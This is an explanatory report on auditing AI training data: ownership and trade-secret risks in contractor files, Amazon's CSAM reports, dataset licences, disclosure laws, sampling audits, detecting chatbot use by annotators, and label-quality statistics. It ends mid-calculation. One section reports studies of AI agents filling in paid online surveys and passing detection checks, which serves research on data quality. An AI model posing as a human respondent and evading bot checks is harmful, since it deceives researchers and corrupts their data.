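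The contractor who made a file often doesn't own it, so even a truthful statement that they made it themselves may not give the developer any right to use it. In the United States, the employer normally owns the copyright in anything an employee produces as part of the job. Many employment contracts also forbid employees to take documents when they leave. Freelancers are more likely to own what they wrote, unless they signed the rights over to the client, as many do. The file may also contain material that the employer couldn't license, such as a customer's sales figures or data from a paid research service.

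Confidentiality is a separate problem, because a trade secret need not include anyone's name. It is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Suppose the haulage company charges $100 for a delivery that costs it $80. The worker deletes the company's name and multiplies every dollar figure by 1.37, making the price $137 and the cost $109.60. The profit margin is still 20%, so a competitor that recognised the routes would know how far it could undercut the company. The worker could change the margin too, but that might destroy the pattern that made the task worth buying.

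Software can search for names and phone numbers, but it can't identify the 20% as secret, because secrecy depends on what competitors already know. The contractor may not know it is secret either, especially years after leaving. For that reason, legal experts cited by Storyboard18 saw significant intellectual property risks in the project.

Some of that risk falls on the developer. Under US law, a company can be liable for acquiring a trade secret if it had reason to know that the supplier was not entitled to disclose it. OpenAI could argue that it told contractors to remove secrets and gave them a tool to do it. A contractor's former employer could respond that anyone who asks thousands of people for real office files should expect to receive some secrets.

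The safest way to get a real file is to ask the company that owns it, which may refuse or want a high price. A developer can also pay specialists to invent realistic work. *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), a summary in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, reports that OpenAI and Handshake did this in a later project called Stagecraft. They paid 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at least $50 an hour to simulate tasks from jobs such as soil science and commercial flying. Each contractor made up a character with goals and work to deliver, then wrote the prompts. Handshake reviewed every submission twice, and OpenAI reviewed it once. This work doesn't require an employer's file, but a specialist who is short of ideas may rebuild an old document from memory, and a reviewer who has never seen the original won't notice.

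A company's code repository, which holds a program's files and the history of changes to them, is often the work of dozens of people. An engineer who can download it usually has no authority to sell it. An AI developer buying the code needs written permission from someone who can sign for the company, such as a director, and should confirm that permission through the company's public contact details.

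Even a director may not be able to license everything in the repository, because outside programmers may have kept the rights to parts they wrote and customers may own other parts. The repository's history also needs checking. Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, keeps old versions, so a password deleted from the current file may still be there. Git also attaches an author's name to each change, which helps show who owns what, but people set that name on their own computers and can enter any name.

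### What Amazon could not tell the police

In 2025, Amazon scanned data for its AI models before training on it, using software that compared files with a database of known child sexual abuse material. It removed the matches and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse that passes such reports to the police. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports that year, most of them from Amazon, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

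Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, told Bloomberg that the reports contained almost nothing about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Her staff therefore couldn't trace it and get it removed, and the police had no leads. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC told her in its reply that the reports included neither the suspect file nor its digital fingerprint.

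In a statement published in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon blamed the "third-party nature of the scanned data" and said it had warned NCMEC in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, that it would not have enough information for the police to act on. The third party was the public web, as Amazon later made clear in its transparency report, and not a labelling vendor. But a developer would face the same problem if a vendor delivered a folder of images without saying where it got them.

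The lack of information may have been deliberate. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, NCMEC told Congress that an Amazon representative said the systems were intentionally designed not to keep information about the content or the user behind it. There can be good reasons to keep little data about people, but an image's web address would have given NCMEC somewhere to start.

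In April 2026, Amazon (2026) sent Senator Chuck Grassley very different numbers. After people reviewed the 1,098,047 reports, the company concluded that 99.60% were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 as abuse material, retracted the rest and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed items "where available". Amazon could therefore recover at least some of the addresses, but it did not explain how it found them or why it had not sent them sooner. By the time it sent them, some of the pages could have moved or disappeared.

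Because the files were missing, NCMEC's staff also could not see that many of the flagged images were harmless. Amazon had deliberately set its software to flag too much rather than too little, but NCMEC learned this only in January 2026, as Pfefferkorn reports.

Lawmakers and the public were also misled, because NCMEC's form had a single, undefined "Generative AI" box for several different situations. Amazon ticked it on about 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn writes that for six months people took these to be reports of AI-generated images, but Amazon says that none were.

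NCMEC also received more than 12,000 reports from other sources about abuse material in AI training data, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). McNulty told Bloomberg that the other companies' AI-related reports included details that police could use, but that was not true of all of them, since another 133,000 did not make clear how AI was involved.

Amazon has since changed its process, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* noted significant improvements in early 2026. By August, people at Amazon were checking matches before reporting them, and its reports included source addresses, file names and the files themselves, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

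Software that collects a file can save its address and download time with almost no effort. A developer should require this of anyone who gathers images or text for it, and should make sure the details stay with the file when somebody copies it into a larger dataset.

### Licences on public datasets

Vendors and workers also build tasks from public datasets. Permission to use a dataset often depends on the licence label its uploader chose. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) checked the licences of 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets. Developers use such data for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds.

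A team of lawyers and machine-learning researchers gathered each dataset's licences from research papers and from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. They looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, because a licence for the accompanying code may not cover the data. They sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required credit, or required people to share modified versions on the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, the team applied the strictest conditions.

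More than 70% of the licences on the hosting sites were "unspecified", and Longpre and colleagues cut this to 30% through their tracing. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different use category from the one the creators had intended, often a more permissive one. A company that trusted the label could have built a commercial product on data meant only for academic research. However, the team relied on what the creators had declared, so even a correctly labelled dataset might contain text that its creator had no right to license.

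Those results are three years old, and researchers have since followed licences further along the supply chain. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) linked datasets to the models trained on them, and those models to nearly 140,000 software repositories. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) then looked for the documents that should accompany the licence labels. They studied 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and selected those where all three had a permissive licence such as MIT. These licences let people reuse the work if they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice.

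Of the 1,015 datasets in this group, 96.5% lacked the full licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Even when a dataset had both, only 27.59% of the models trained on it preserved the notice. The applications were much more likely to have complete paperwork of their own, and 74.2% did.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence, which is a legal risk. A creator who marks her own data "MIT" presumably wants people to use it even if the documents are missing, so a mislabelled dataset seems more likely to be used against its owner's wishes. A developer can guard against both problems by finding the creator's own page and keeping a dated copy of the licence text. When it buys a codebase, it can also run ScanCode, the program Jewitt and colleagues used, which recognises more than 32,000 licence texts and variants. ScanCode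 won't find copied code whose licence has been deleted.

### What the disclosure laws reveal

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must follow a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template divides sources into broad groups, including public datasets, private datasets, web pages, user data and AI-generated material. Companies must name the websites from which they took the most data. A general description is usually enough for a private dataset from another company, unless the dataset is already publicly known.

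Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include personal information or copyrighted material. The developer may give the number of items in the datasets as a range.

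Suppose a developer trained on the haulage workbook. The developer's public summary might mention "business documents from commercial data suppliers" and put the number of items between 10,000 and 100,000. The haulage company couldn't tell from this summary that its own file was included. If the developer used the workbook only for testing, the EU summary wouldn't cover it, while California's law counts testing as part of training.

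The laws were not meant to trace single items, and publishing the full records would expose the secrets a haulage company wants to protect. The summaries are more useful for spotting contradictions. If a developer declares that it bought no datasets but a vendor names it as a customer, a regulator has a reason to ask for the full records.

### Tracing a sample of 300

A developer that has the records can test them on a random sample. Suppose it has bought 50,000 tasks. It picks 300 at random and tries to follow each one back to the source in its record, and all 300 check out. If u is the share of all the tasks that would fail this check, the chance of drawing 300 without a single failure is:

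(1 − u)^300

When u is 1%, this comes to about 4.9%. Setting the chance at exactly 5% gives the upper limit:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that less than about 1% of the tasks would fail, or fewer than 500 of the 50,000. A vendor with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the audit less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular vendor is honest, which also depends on what else the developer knows about it.

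Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same answer:

| Tasks checked without a failure | Upper limit on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The developer must not swap the failed task for another and report a clean sample.

The calculation works only if the developer chooses the tasks itself, from a complete list of what it received. A vendor that knew the selection in advance could fix those records first. The developer also has to draw tasks individually, because if it picks 30 workers and checks ten tasks from each, it may miss the few workers who submitted most of the bad material.

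Unanswered enquiries have to count as failures. If 40 former employers never reply and the developer leaves out their tasks, the remaining 260 may be the easiest to trace. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. An auditor who misses half of them can support a limit of only about 2%.

An auditor may miss every sign of a good forgery. For example, a worker could invent a haulage company and get a chatbot to write its delivery-cost workbook. He could set up a website for the company, write a letter from its finance director and give an email address for the director that he controls. The checksum would match because he computed it from the fake workbook. When the auditor emailed the finance director, the worker would reply and confirm everything.

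If 10,000 of the 50,000 tasks came from such workers, about 60 of the 300 in the sample would be forgeries, and all 60 would pass. The 1% limit would still be correct for the share of tasks that would fail this check, even though a fifth of all the tasks had a false origin. Checking 3,000 tasks the same way would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

A better check uses information the worker doesn't control. The auditor can look for the haulage company in the official company register, call the number on a site the worker didn't create, and ask for the checksum of the company's own copy. Because this takes longer, the developer might do it for a random 59 of the 300 and accept a limit of 5%. The invented company would fail at the first step, but a real finance director who signed a false letter as a favour to a friend would probably pass.

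## Finding out whether the labels are a person's own work

The contractors who review other people's work on OpenAI projects also look for signs that a chatbot did it. In September 2026, Cox reported for 404 Media on a document with instructions for these reviewers. It forbids them to use GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text, or any other AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable". Reviewers are told to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and never to tell a worker why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide. The clues include repetitive wording, chatbot-like punctuation and very fast work.

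Documents show the rules, but the evidence that workers break them comes mostly from three contractors, whom Cox kept anonymous because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for breaking the rules. One said colleagues post examples on Slack and ask "Is this AI?", and that the answer is usually yes. This doesn't show how common AI use is overall, because people post only what already looks suspicious. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

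Mercor bans AI use and told Cox that it invests heavily in tools to detect it, but gave no error rates. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the report included no detailed reply from OpenAI. Mercor's investment is compatible with the ban on detectors because a vendor's software can record how somebody works, while a reviewer usually sees only the finished text.

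### Two estimates from 2023

Researchers still quote an estimate from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), published the year after ChatGPT's release. The team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They collected 46 summaries from 44 people and recorded every keystroke, copy and paste.

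GPTZero identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT as AI-written, so they built their own classifier to tell human-written text from AI-written text. They trained it on ChatGPT summaries and on summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed. It correctly classified 99% of the examples held back from training.

The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries at least a 50% probability of being AI-written, and 15 of them at least 98%. From these two counts, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals together span 20% to 61%.

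The keystroke records served only to check the classifier. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human-written. Workers pasted text into 41 summaries, but it was often phrases from the abstract itself, so pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use. Thirteen of those 41 summaries had almost no text in common with the abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of the 13 AI-written.

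In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to reduce AI use. They moved the task to Prolific, a platform built for academic research, and divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% of workers used a language model. The estimate fell to 15.9% when the researchers told workers not to use one and showed the abstract as an image, which prevented copying. Blocking copy and paste worked equally well. Asking people to summarise "in your own words" made almost no difference.

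The direct request also had a drawback, because the summaries that still looked human contained fewer of the abstract's key terms. Of 31 workers who left near-certain signs of AI use, such as text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

These percentages are based on the tools available in 2023 and on a task unusually well suited to chatbots. A contractor choosing between two replies has less to gain from using a chatbot, but also leaves less evidence of having used one.

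### AI agents in paid online studies

An AI agent can now open a survey in a browser, read the questions and submit answers on its own. In early 2026, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues ran nine agent set-ups through one survey 40 times each and compared the results with those of 3,242 people (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026). Every set-up failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. Written answers were the best way to tell agents from people. Three of the set-ups ran entirely on the researchers' own computer, so each completed survey cost only the electricity.

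It is less clear how many people use agents this way. Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Their detector flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on each of the other platforms. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of modern agents.

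Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. Some of the gap between the two studies may come from human carelessness. People at home probably pay less attention than people with a researcher in the building, and a careless person can fail a test for AI.

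Prolific paid for the Gordon study and built the detector it used, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI can get through online surveys, objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders couldn't examine the detector. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues question his evidence that AI contamination is substantial, but one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

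In trials, the detector recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, advertises the company's bot checks as having "100% accuracy in internal testing". But by the provenance audit's calculation, no errors in 124 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 2.4%, so a platform where the tool flags 1% of respondents may have no AI agents.

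Neither study covers specialists who pass an identity check and earn $50 an hour, so a developer can't assume that the rates they found apply to its vendor and has to test the vendor's work.

### Keystrokes and other work records

In summer 2025, for *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy and recorded how they filled it in. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from somewhere else, anyone who pasted as many times as there were open questions, and anyone who admitted using AI. One participant pasted an answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", a pop-up label from ChatGPT's website, then deleted those words before submitting.

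By these rules, 8% of Prolific participants and 83.7% of MTurk participants had used AI on the same five-minute survey. A simpler rule that flagged anyone who copied or pasted would have flagged many more. Among all participants who could copy and paste, 30.7% did so at least once, and in a Prolific pilot that Rilla and colleagues describe in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% tried to copy or paste. Some of them may have been looking up a word. Even the stricter rules can wrongly flag someone who drafts every answer in a word processor.

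A worker who retypes a chatbot's answer leaves no paste for the software to record. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people bother, because retyping saves no time on a short survey. But it would save a lot of time on expert work, since a lawyer might need an hour to write a 300-word analysis but can retype one in under ten minutes.

Blocking copy and paste makes cheating harder, but it also removes the best evidence of it. When Xu and Malkin blocked both on MTurk, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Also, 13.7% of the responses had no keystroke data, perhaps because those participants had disabled the recording.

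Keystroke recording is intrusive, and a clipboard record can capture a password or private message the worker copied. Xu and Malkin told participants in advance that they would record typing, clicks, mouse movements and internet addresses. The number of clicks proved useless for detecting AI, and switching between browser tabs was a poor indicator, so a vendor has little reason to collect either. The vendor could also record the length of each paste and whether the text came from the task page, without keeping the text itself.

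### Completion times

Checking how long the work took is less intrusive, since vendors that pay by the hour already record the time. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use in work they had paid for, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign.

In Xu and Malkin's study, by contrast, suspected AI users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with about six for everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance. Moving text between two windows takes time, and some people may do something else while the chatbot writes.

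A very short completion time shows that a worker didn't do the task properly. At 250 words a minute, reading two 400-word replies takes more than three minutes, so a worker who rates them after 20 seconds hasn't read both. The vendor can reject that label without knowing whether the worker guessed or asked a chatbot. But a worker who knows about the timer can wait before submitting.

False accusations come mainly from setting the minimum time too high. An experienced doctor may finish in half the average time because she has seen many similar cases. The vendor should base the minimum on the fastest time in which anybody could read the material, and allow for tasks where one reply is so obviously wrong that nobody needs to read all of it.

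### Text classifiers and human readers

A classifier needs text, so it can't tell from scores alone, such as six against three, whether a person chose them. Reviewers on Project Lily also write criticisms, which a classifier could examine, but a worker might choose the scores herself and have a chatbot write the criticism, or the other way round.

The 2023 classifier did well partly because it was trained for a single task and one company's models. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research showing that detectors do much worse when someone has paraphrased the text or the subject is unfamiliar. Text that a person and a chatbot wrote together is even harder to detect. Only five of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use relied on a detector.

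Human readers don't always suspect the same participants as those identified by copying records or admissions. Xu and Malkin had two researchers read every response. The readers accepted 11 participants who had admitted using AI or been flagged by the copying records, and suspected six who had neither admitted it nor been flagged. Nobody knows which of these judgments were right, because the study had no independent record of which participants used AI.

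One survey question happened to be good at catching AI use. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. A clue like this stops working once workers hear about it, which is presumably why the OpenAI reviewers have to keep their reasons to themselves.

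But that secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Someone who learned English from textbooks, or who follows the vendor's template closely, may write in the even, formal style that readers associate with chatbots. If she doesn't know which answers looked suspicious, she can't produce her drafts or explain herself. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 17 had rejected suspected submissions and seven had withheld payment. A vendor could keep its general list of clues secret but show the worker the disputed answers and have someone other than the accuser hear her explanation.

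A reviewer can read finished text without monitoring the worker. But pasting the text into an outside detector sends it to another company, and on Project Lily the text may describe a real person's conversation with ChatGPT.

### Live interviews

In a live interview, a reviewer calls the worker, shows her two or three of her recent answers and asks how she reached them. The reviewer then gives her a similar task to talk through. Someone renting a cardiologist's account would probably struggle to explain why one reading of a heart trace was better than another.

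A real cardiologist who had used a chatbot to save time could easily explain the labels in an interview. Interviews are therefore much better at finding people who lack the expertise than people who have it but didn't use it. A coach in the same room or a chatbot on a second screen can also help someone get through a call.

The interviewer also sees the worker's face and often her home. Honest people can do badly because they are nervous, have a poor connection or can't remember a task from three weeks ago. Interviewing soon after the work and putting the original task on screen would help them remember. At 20 minutes each, 10,000 interviews would take more than 3,300 hours, so a vendor will normally interview only people another check has flagged and a small random sample of the rest.

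### Scoring without known answers

For multiple-choice labels, a developer can compare workers' answers and look for agreement that copying from a chatbot can't explain. Counting how often workers agree doesn't work, because two people who copy the same chatbot will agree almost perfectly. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding this agreement. The method is a form of peer prediction, a family of techniques that score people by comparing their answers with other people's.

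The developer first asks a chatbot to label the same pairs of replies, then groups the pairs by its answer. Suppose it takes all the pairs where the chatbot preferred reply A. For each two workers, it calculates:

score = agreement on the same pair − agreement on different pairs

The second term compares, for example, one worker's answer on pair 12 with the other's on pair 40. Two workers who copied the chatbot chose A every time, so their answers agree whether they are compared on the same pair or on different pairs, and their score is 1 − 1 = 0.

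Two careful readers sometimes see that the chatbot was wrong. Suppose each prefers reply B on 30% of these pairs, and both prefer it on 24%. Both then choose A on 64%, so they agree on 88% of the pairs. If one reader's answer on one pair were compared with the other's answer on a different pair, they would match only by chance, 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. Their score is the difference between the two rates, 0.88 − 0.58 = 0.30. A worker who clicks at random scores about zero when compared with anyone.

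Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies, each labelled by four people. They replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. Given a random pair of one genuine worker and one cheater, the method ranked the genuine worker higher about 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for older methods and 50% for guessing.

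Some of the genuine workers still scored below the average cheater. They may have had harder tasks, or may actually have been cheating. A thoughtful person with unusual taste could also score badly, because the method rewards disagreeing with the chatbot only when another worker disagrees in the same way.

The method works best if the developer queries the same model as the cheaters, and it can miss someone who reads both replies and blends her own view with the chatbot's. It also requires at least two people to label each pair, which raises the cost, but it doesn't require keystroke logs, screenshots or interviews. A developer can use the scores to decide whose work to examine first, but they are too error-prone to be the only grounds for dismissing anyone.

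### How many flags are right

Even a good detector can be wrong about half the people it accuses if few of them are cheating. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written submissions and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and a vendor runs it on 10,000 submissions:

| | If 20% are AI-written | If 2% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written submissions | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 1,600 | 160 |
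| Human submissions | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrong flags | 160 | 196 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 45% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but the second has so many honest submissions that the 2% it wrongly flags outnumber the AI-written ones it catches. A vendor that removed every flagged worker would then remove more innocent workers than guilty ones.

The errors also build up over time. An honest worker who submits 20 tasks has a 33% chance of at least one wrong flag:

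1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

Her chance of three or more flags is below 1%, while a worker who fakes all 20 can expect about 16. This is a good reason to judge the overall pattern, as the OpenAI document instructs. But the calculation assumes that the flags are independent. If something about her style triggers the detector, it may flag her every time.

The vendor can still estimate how much of the work is AI-written without knowing which submissions they are. Let c be the share of AI-written work that the detector catches, f the share of human work it wrongly flags, and t the true share that is AI-written. The flagged share, q, is then:

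q = ct + f(1 − t)

Solving for t gives:

t = (q − f) / (c − f)

In the first column, the detector flags 1,760 of 10,000 submissions, or 17.6%, so t = (0.176 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 20%. In the second, it flags 3.56%, so t = 2%. Veselovsky and colleagues made the same kind of correction in their follow-up on Prolific, which raised one estimate from 33.3% to 35.4%.

When cheating is rare, the estimate depends heavily on f. If the detector flags 3% of human work instead of 2%, a flagged share of 3.56% means only about 0.7% is AI-written. If it flags 1%, the estimate is about 3.2%. The same errors would move the 20% estimate only to 19% or 21%. If q is below f, the formula gives a negative share, which usually means f is wrong for this group of workers.

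To measure f, the vendor needs work that it knows people wrote themselves, for example in a supervised room. To measure c, it needs known AI-written work that resembles what cheats submit, which is harder to get. Xu and Malkin asked 88 student volunteers to answer with or without AI, and found that the students behaved differently from online workers. Some students pasted in long chatbot answers without shortening them, which made them easy to spot. A detector tested on such answers will seem better than it is.

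### Whether to ban AI assistance

The main argument for a ban is that it keeps human judgement independent of the model. If OpenAI pays a worker to choose the better of two replies and she asks ChatGPT, OpenAI is paying for ChatGPT's rating of its own output. Any existing fault in the model, such as a bias toward long answers, then appears in the labels as a human preference.

AI help also makes answers more alike. In the 2023 follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, AI-written summaries scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for human-written ones. Training repeatedly on AI-generated text can degrade a model, but IBTimes Australia points out that the 404 Media report doesn't show this has happened at OpenAI.

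People who would allow AI assistance point out that unaided workers make many mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways of labelling which of two answers is better. On its two measures of agreement, people reached 81% and 76% without AI, 87% and 77% with a language model, and 93% and 84% when retrieved examples were added. AI helped most on objective tasks, where a model with the right tools can verify an answer. On matters of taste, higher agreement might only mean that more people had accepted the same suggestion.

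Human and AI labels can be combined without showing people the AI's answer. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, had 415 MTurk workers sort passages from research papers into categories such as method and finding. The workers' combined labels were at best 81.5% accurate, and GPT-4's were 83.6%. Merging the two sets afterwards raised accuracy to 87.5%, because people were better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at the other categories. If the workers had simply accepted GPT-4's suggestions, merging would not have improved accuracy.

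A developer can test whether AI suggestions sway its own workers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compares labels from people who saw AI suggestions in one of three formats with labels from people who worked without help. Five unaided people labeled each of the 200 quotations.

Disclosed assistance is easier to police if the vendor builds the assistant into its own platform. The vendor can then log what the assistant suggested and what the worker changed, without monitoring the rest of her screen. Asking workers whether they used AI is unreliable. None of the 150 Prolific participants in Xu and Malkin's study admitted using it, even though they had been promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay, and the copying records suggested that five of them had.

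A ban on AI assistants makes most sense for preference labels and human comparison scores, where the developer is paying for the person's own view or unaided performance. For factual work, such as checking a tax calculation, the worker can submit her own answer before opening the assistant, and the vendor can keep both versions. This takes longer, but the developer gets an unaided label and can measure whether the help improved it. If workers change most of their answers to match the assistant's, either their first answers were careless or the final labels are the assistant's work rather than their own.

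## Measuring label quality and deciding whether to accept a batch

A worker who never uses a chatbot can still give wrong answers. If a vendor delivers 10,000 preference labels, the developer wants to know how many are right before paying, but having experts redo them all would cost more than the labels themselves.

### Gold items

The cheapest check is done during labeling. The vendor mixes in gold items, which look like the other tasks but have known answers, and counts how many each worker gets right.

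A short gold test lets some random clickers through. With two choices per item, a random clicker's chance of getting at least eight out of ten right is:

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

If a test has ten two-choice items and a pass mark of eight, someone guessing at random has about a 5.5% chance of passing, because 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers have at least eight right. The test would also fail about 7% of workers whose true accuracy is 90%. With 20 items and a pass mark of 16, the guesser's chance of passing falls to 0.6%, and only about 4% of the 90% workers fail.

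Workers who recognise the test items can share the answers, so a buyer needs new ones. In a study by He and colleagues, MTurk workers sorted passages from research papers. The team released 200 abstracts in four batches, and one of the researchers labelled ten abstracts from each batch. The team then inspected the work of people who scored badly on those ten, agreed least with the majority or most often chose the rare category "Other". It barred anyone who seemed to be spamming or was consistently wrong. A buyer can prevent leaks by choosing the ten only after the work comes in.

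The answer key may contain errors too. The researcher who labelled those abstracts, a computer science student, agreed with a biomedical expert on 85.9% of the passages in the whole study, so a worker who always agreed with the expert would have scored about 86% against the student's key.

Gold items also tend to have obvious answers, because those are the easiest to settle, so a worker's score on them may overstate her accuracy on hard tasks. A worker who pastes answers from a chatbot will score as well as the chatbot does.

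### Asking several people

Many datasets have only one label per item, to save money or because qualified people are scarce, as Klie, Haladjian and colleagues note in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024). Paying several people to label the same item costs more, but their combined answer can be better than any one person's. If three workers make their mistakes independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

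0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

With five such workers, the figure rises to 94.2%. A vendor can get the same result as three votes without always paying for the third, because it matters only when the first two differ. Two workers who are each 80% accurate disagree on 32% of items, so the vendor needs an average of 2.32 labels per item.

If all three workers paste from the same chatbot, and the chatbot is right 80% of the time, they agree on every item and their majority is still right only 80% of the time. The developer pays for three labels per item but gets no more information than one would provide. Voting also lowers accuracy when most workers misunderstand a question. If three independent workers are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right about 35% of the time.

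### Cohen's kappa

Repeated labels also let the developer measure how often workers agree, but raw agreement can look high by luck. If two workers each choose reply A nine times in ten without reading anything, they will agree on 82% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two would agree if each kept the same overall mix of answers but gave them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table gives two pairs of workers who each labelled 100 items and agreed on 80:

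| | Answers evenly split | Both chose A 90 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose A | 40 | 80 |
| Both chose B | 40 | 0 |
| They disagreed | 20 | 20 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 |
| Kappa | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 | (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ −0.11 |

The workers in the right-hand column each chose B ten times, but never on the same item. If B means "this reply is dangerous", the developer has 20 warnings, none confirmed by the other worker. A developer who looked only at the raw agreement of 80% would miss this.

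Kappa can be low even when the workers are accurate. Two workers who label independently and are each right 90% of the time will have a kappa of 0.64 if A and B are the right answer equally often. If A is right for 95% of items, their kappa falls to about 0.25, although they are just as accurate. A developer therefore shouldn't set one minimum kappa for every project. For preference labels, the developer can avoid most of this problem by shuffling which reply appears on the left, so that "left" and "right" are each correct about half the time. A worker who still chooses the left-hand reply 90% of the time probably isn't reading the replies.

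When there are more than two workers, or when they score items from one to seven, developers can use related measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which also works when some workers skip items. None of these measures can detect a mistake that all the workers make. If three people paste their labels from one chatbot, and it gives all three the same label for each item but different labels for different items, kappa is a perfect 1 even if the labels are wrong.

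### Estimating each worker's accuracy

A majority vote counts a careless worker's label as much as a careful worker's. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight workers' labels without gold items in 1979, originally to work out patients' true answers from conflicting records.

Suppose workers X, Y and Z each label the same 100 pairs of replies, and A and B are equally likely to be right:

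| Result | Number of pairs | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 | 99% | 99% |
| Only X differs | 11 | 64% | 22% |
| Only Y differs | 21 | 89% | 95% |
| Only Z differs | 21 | 89% | 95% |

The calculation starts by treating the majority answer as the truth. X matches it on 89 pairs, and Y and Z on 79 each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 89%, 79% and 79%.

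The next step uses those estimates to judge each pair. A worker with 89% accuracy is right about 8.09 times for every time she is wrong, and a worker with 79% accuracy about 3.76 times. Where X stands alone against Y and Z, the odds that Y and Z are right are:

3.76 × 3.76 / 8.09 ≈ 1.75 to 1

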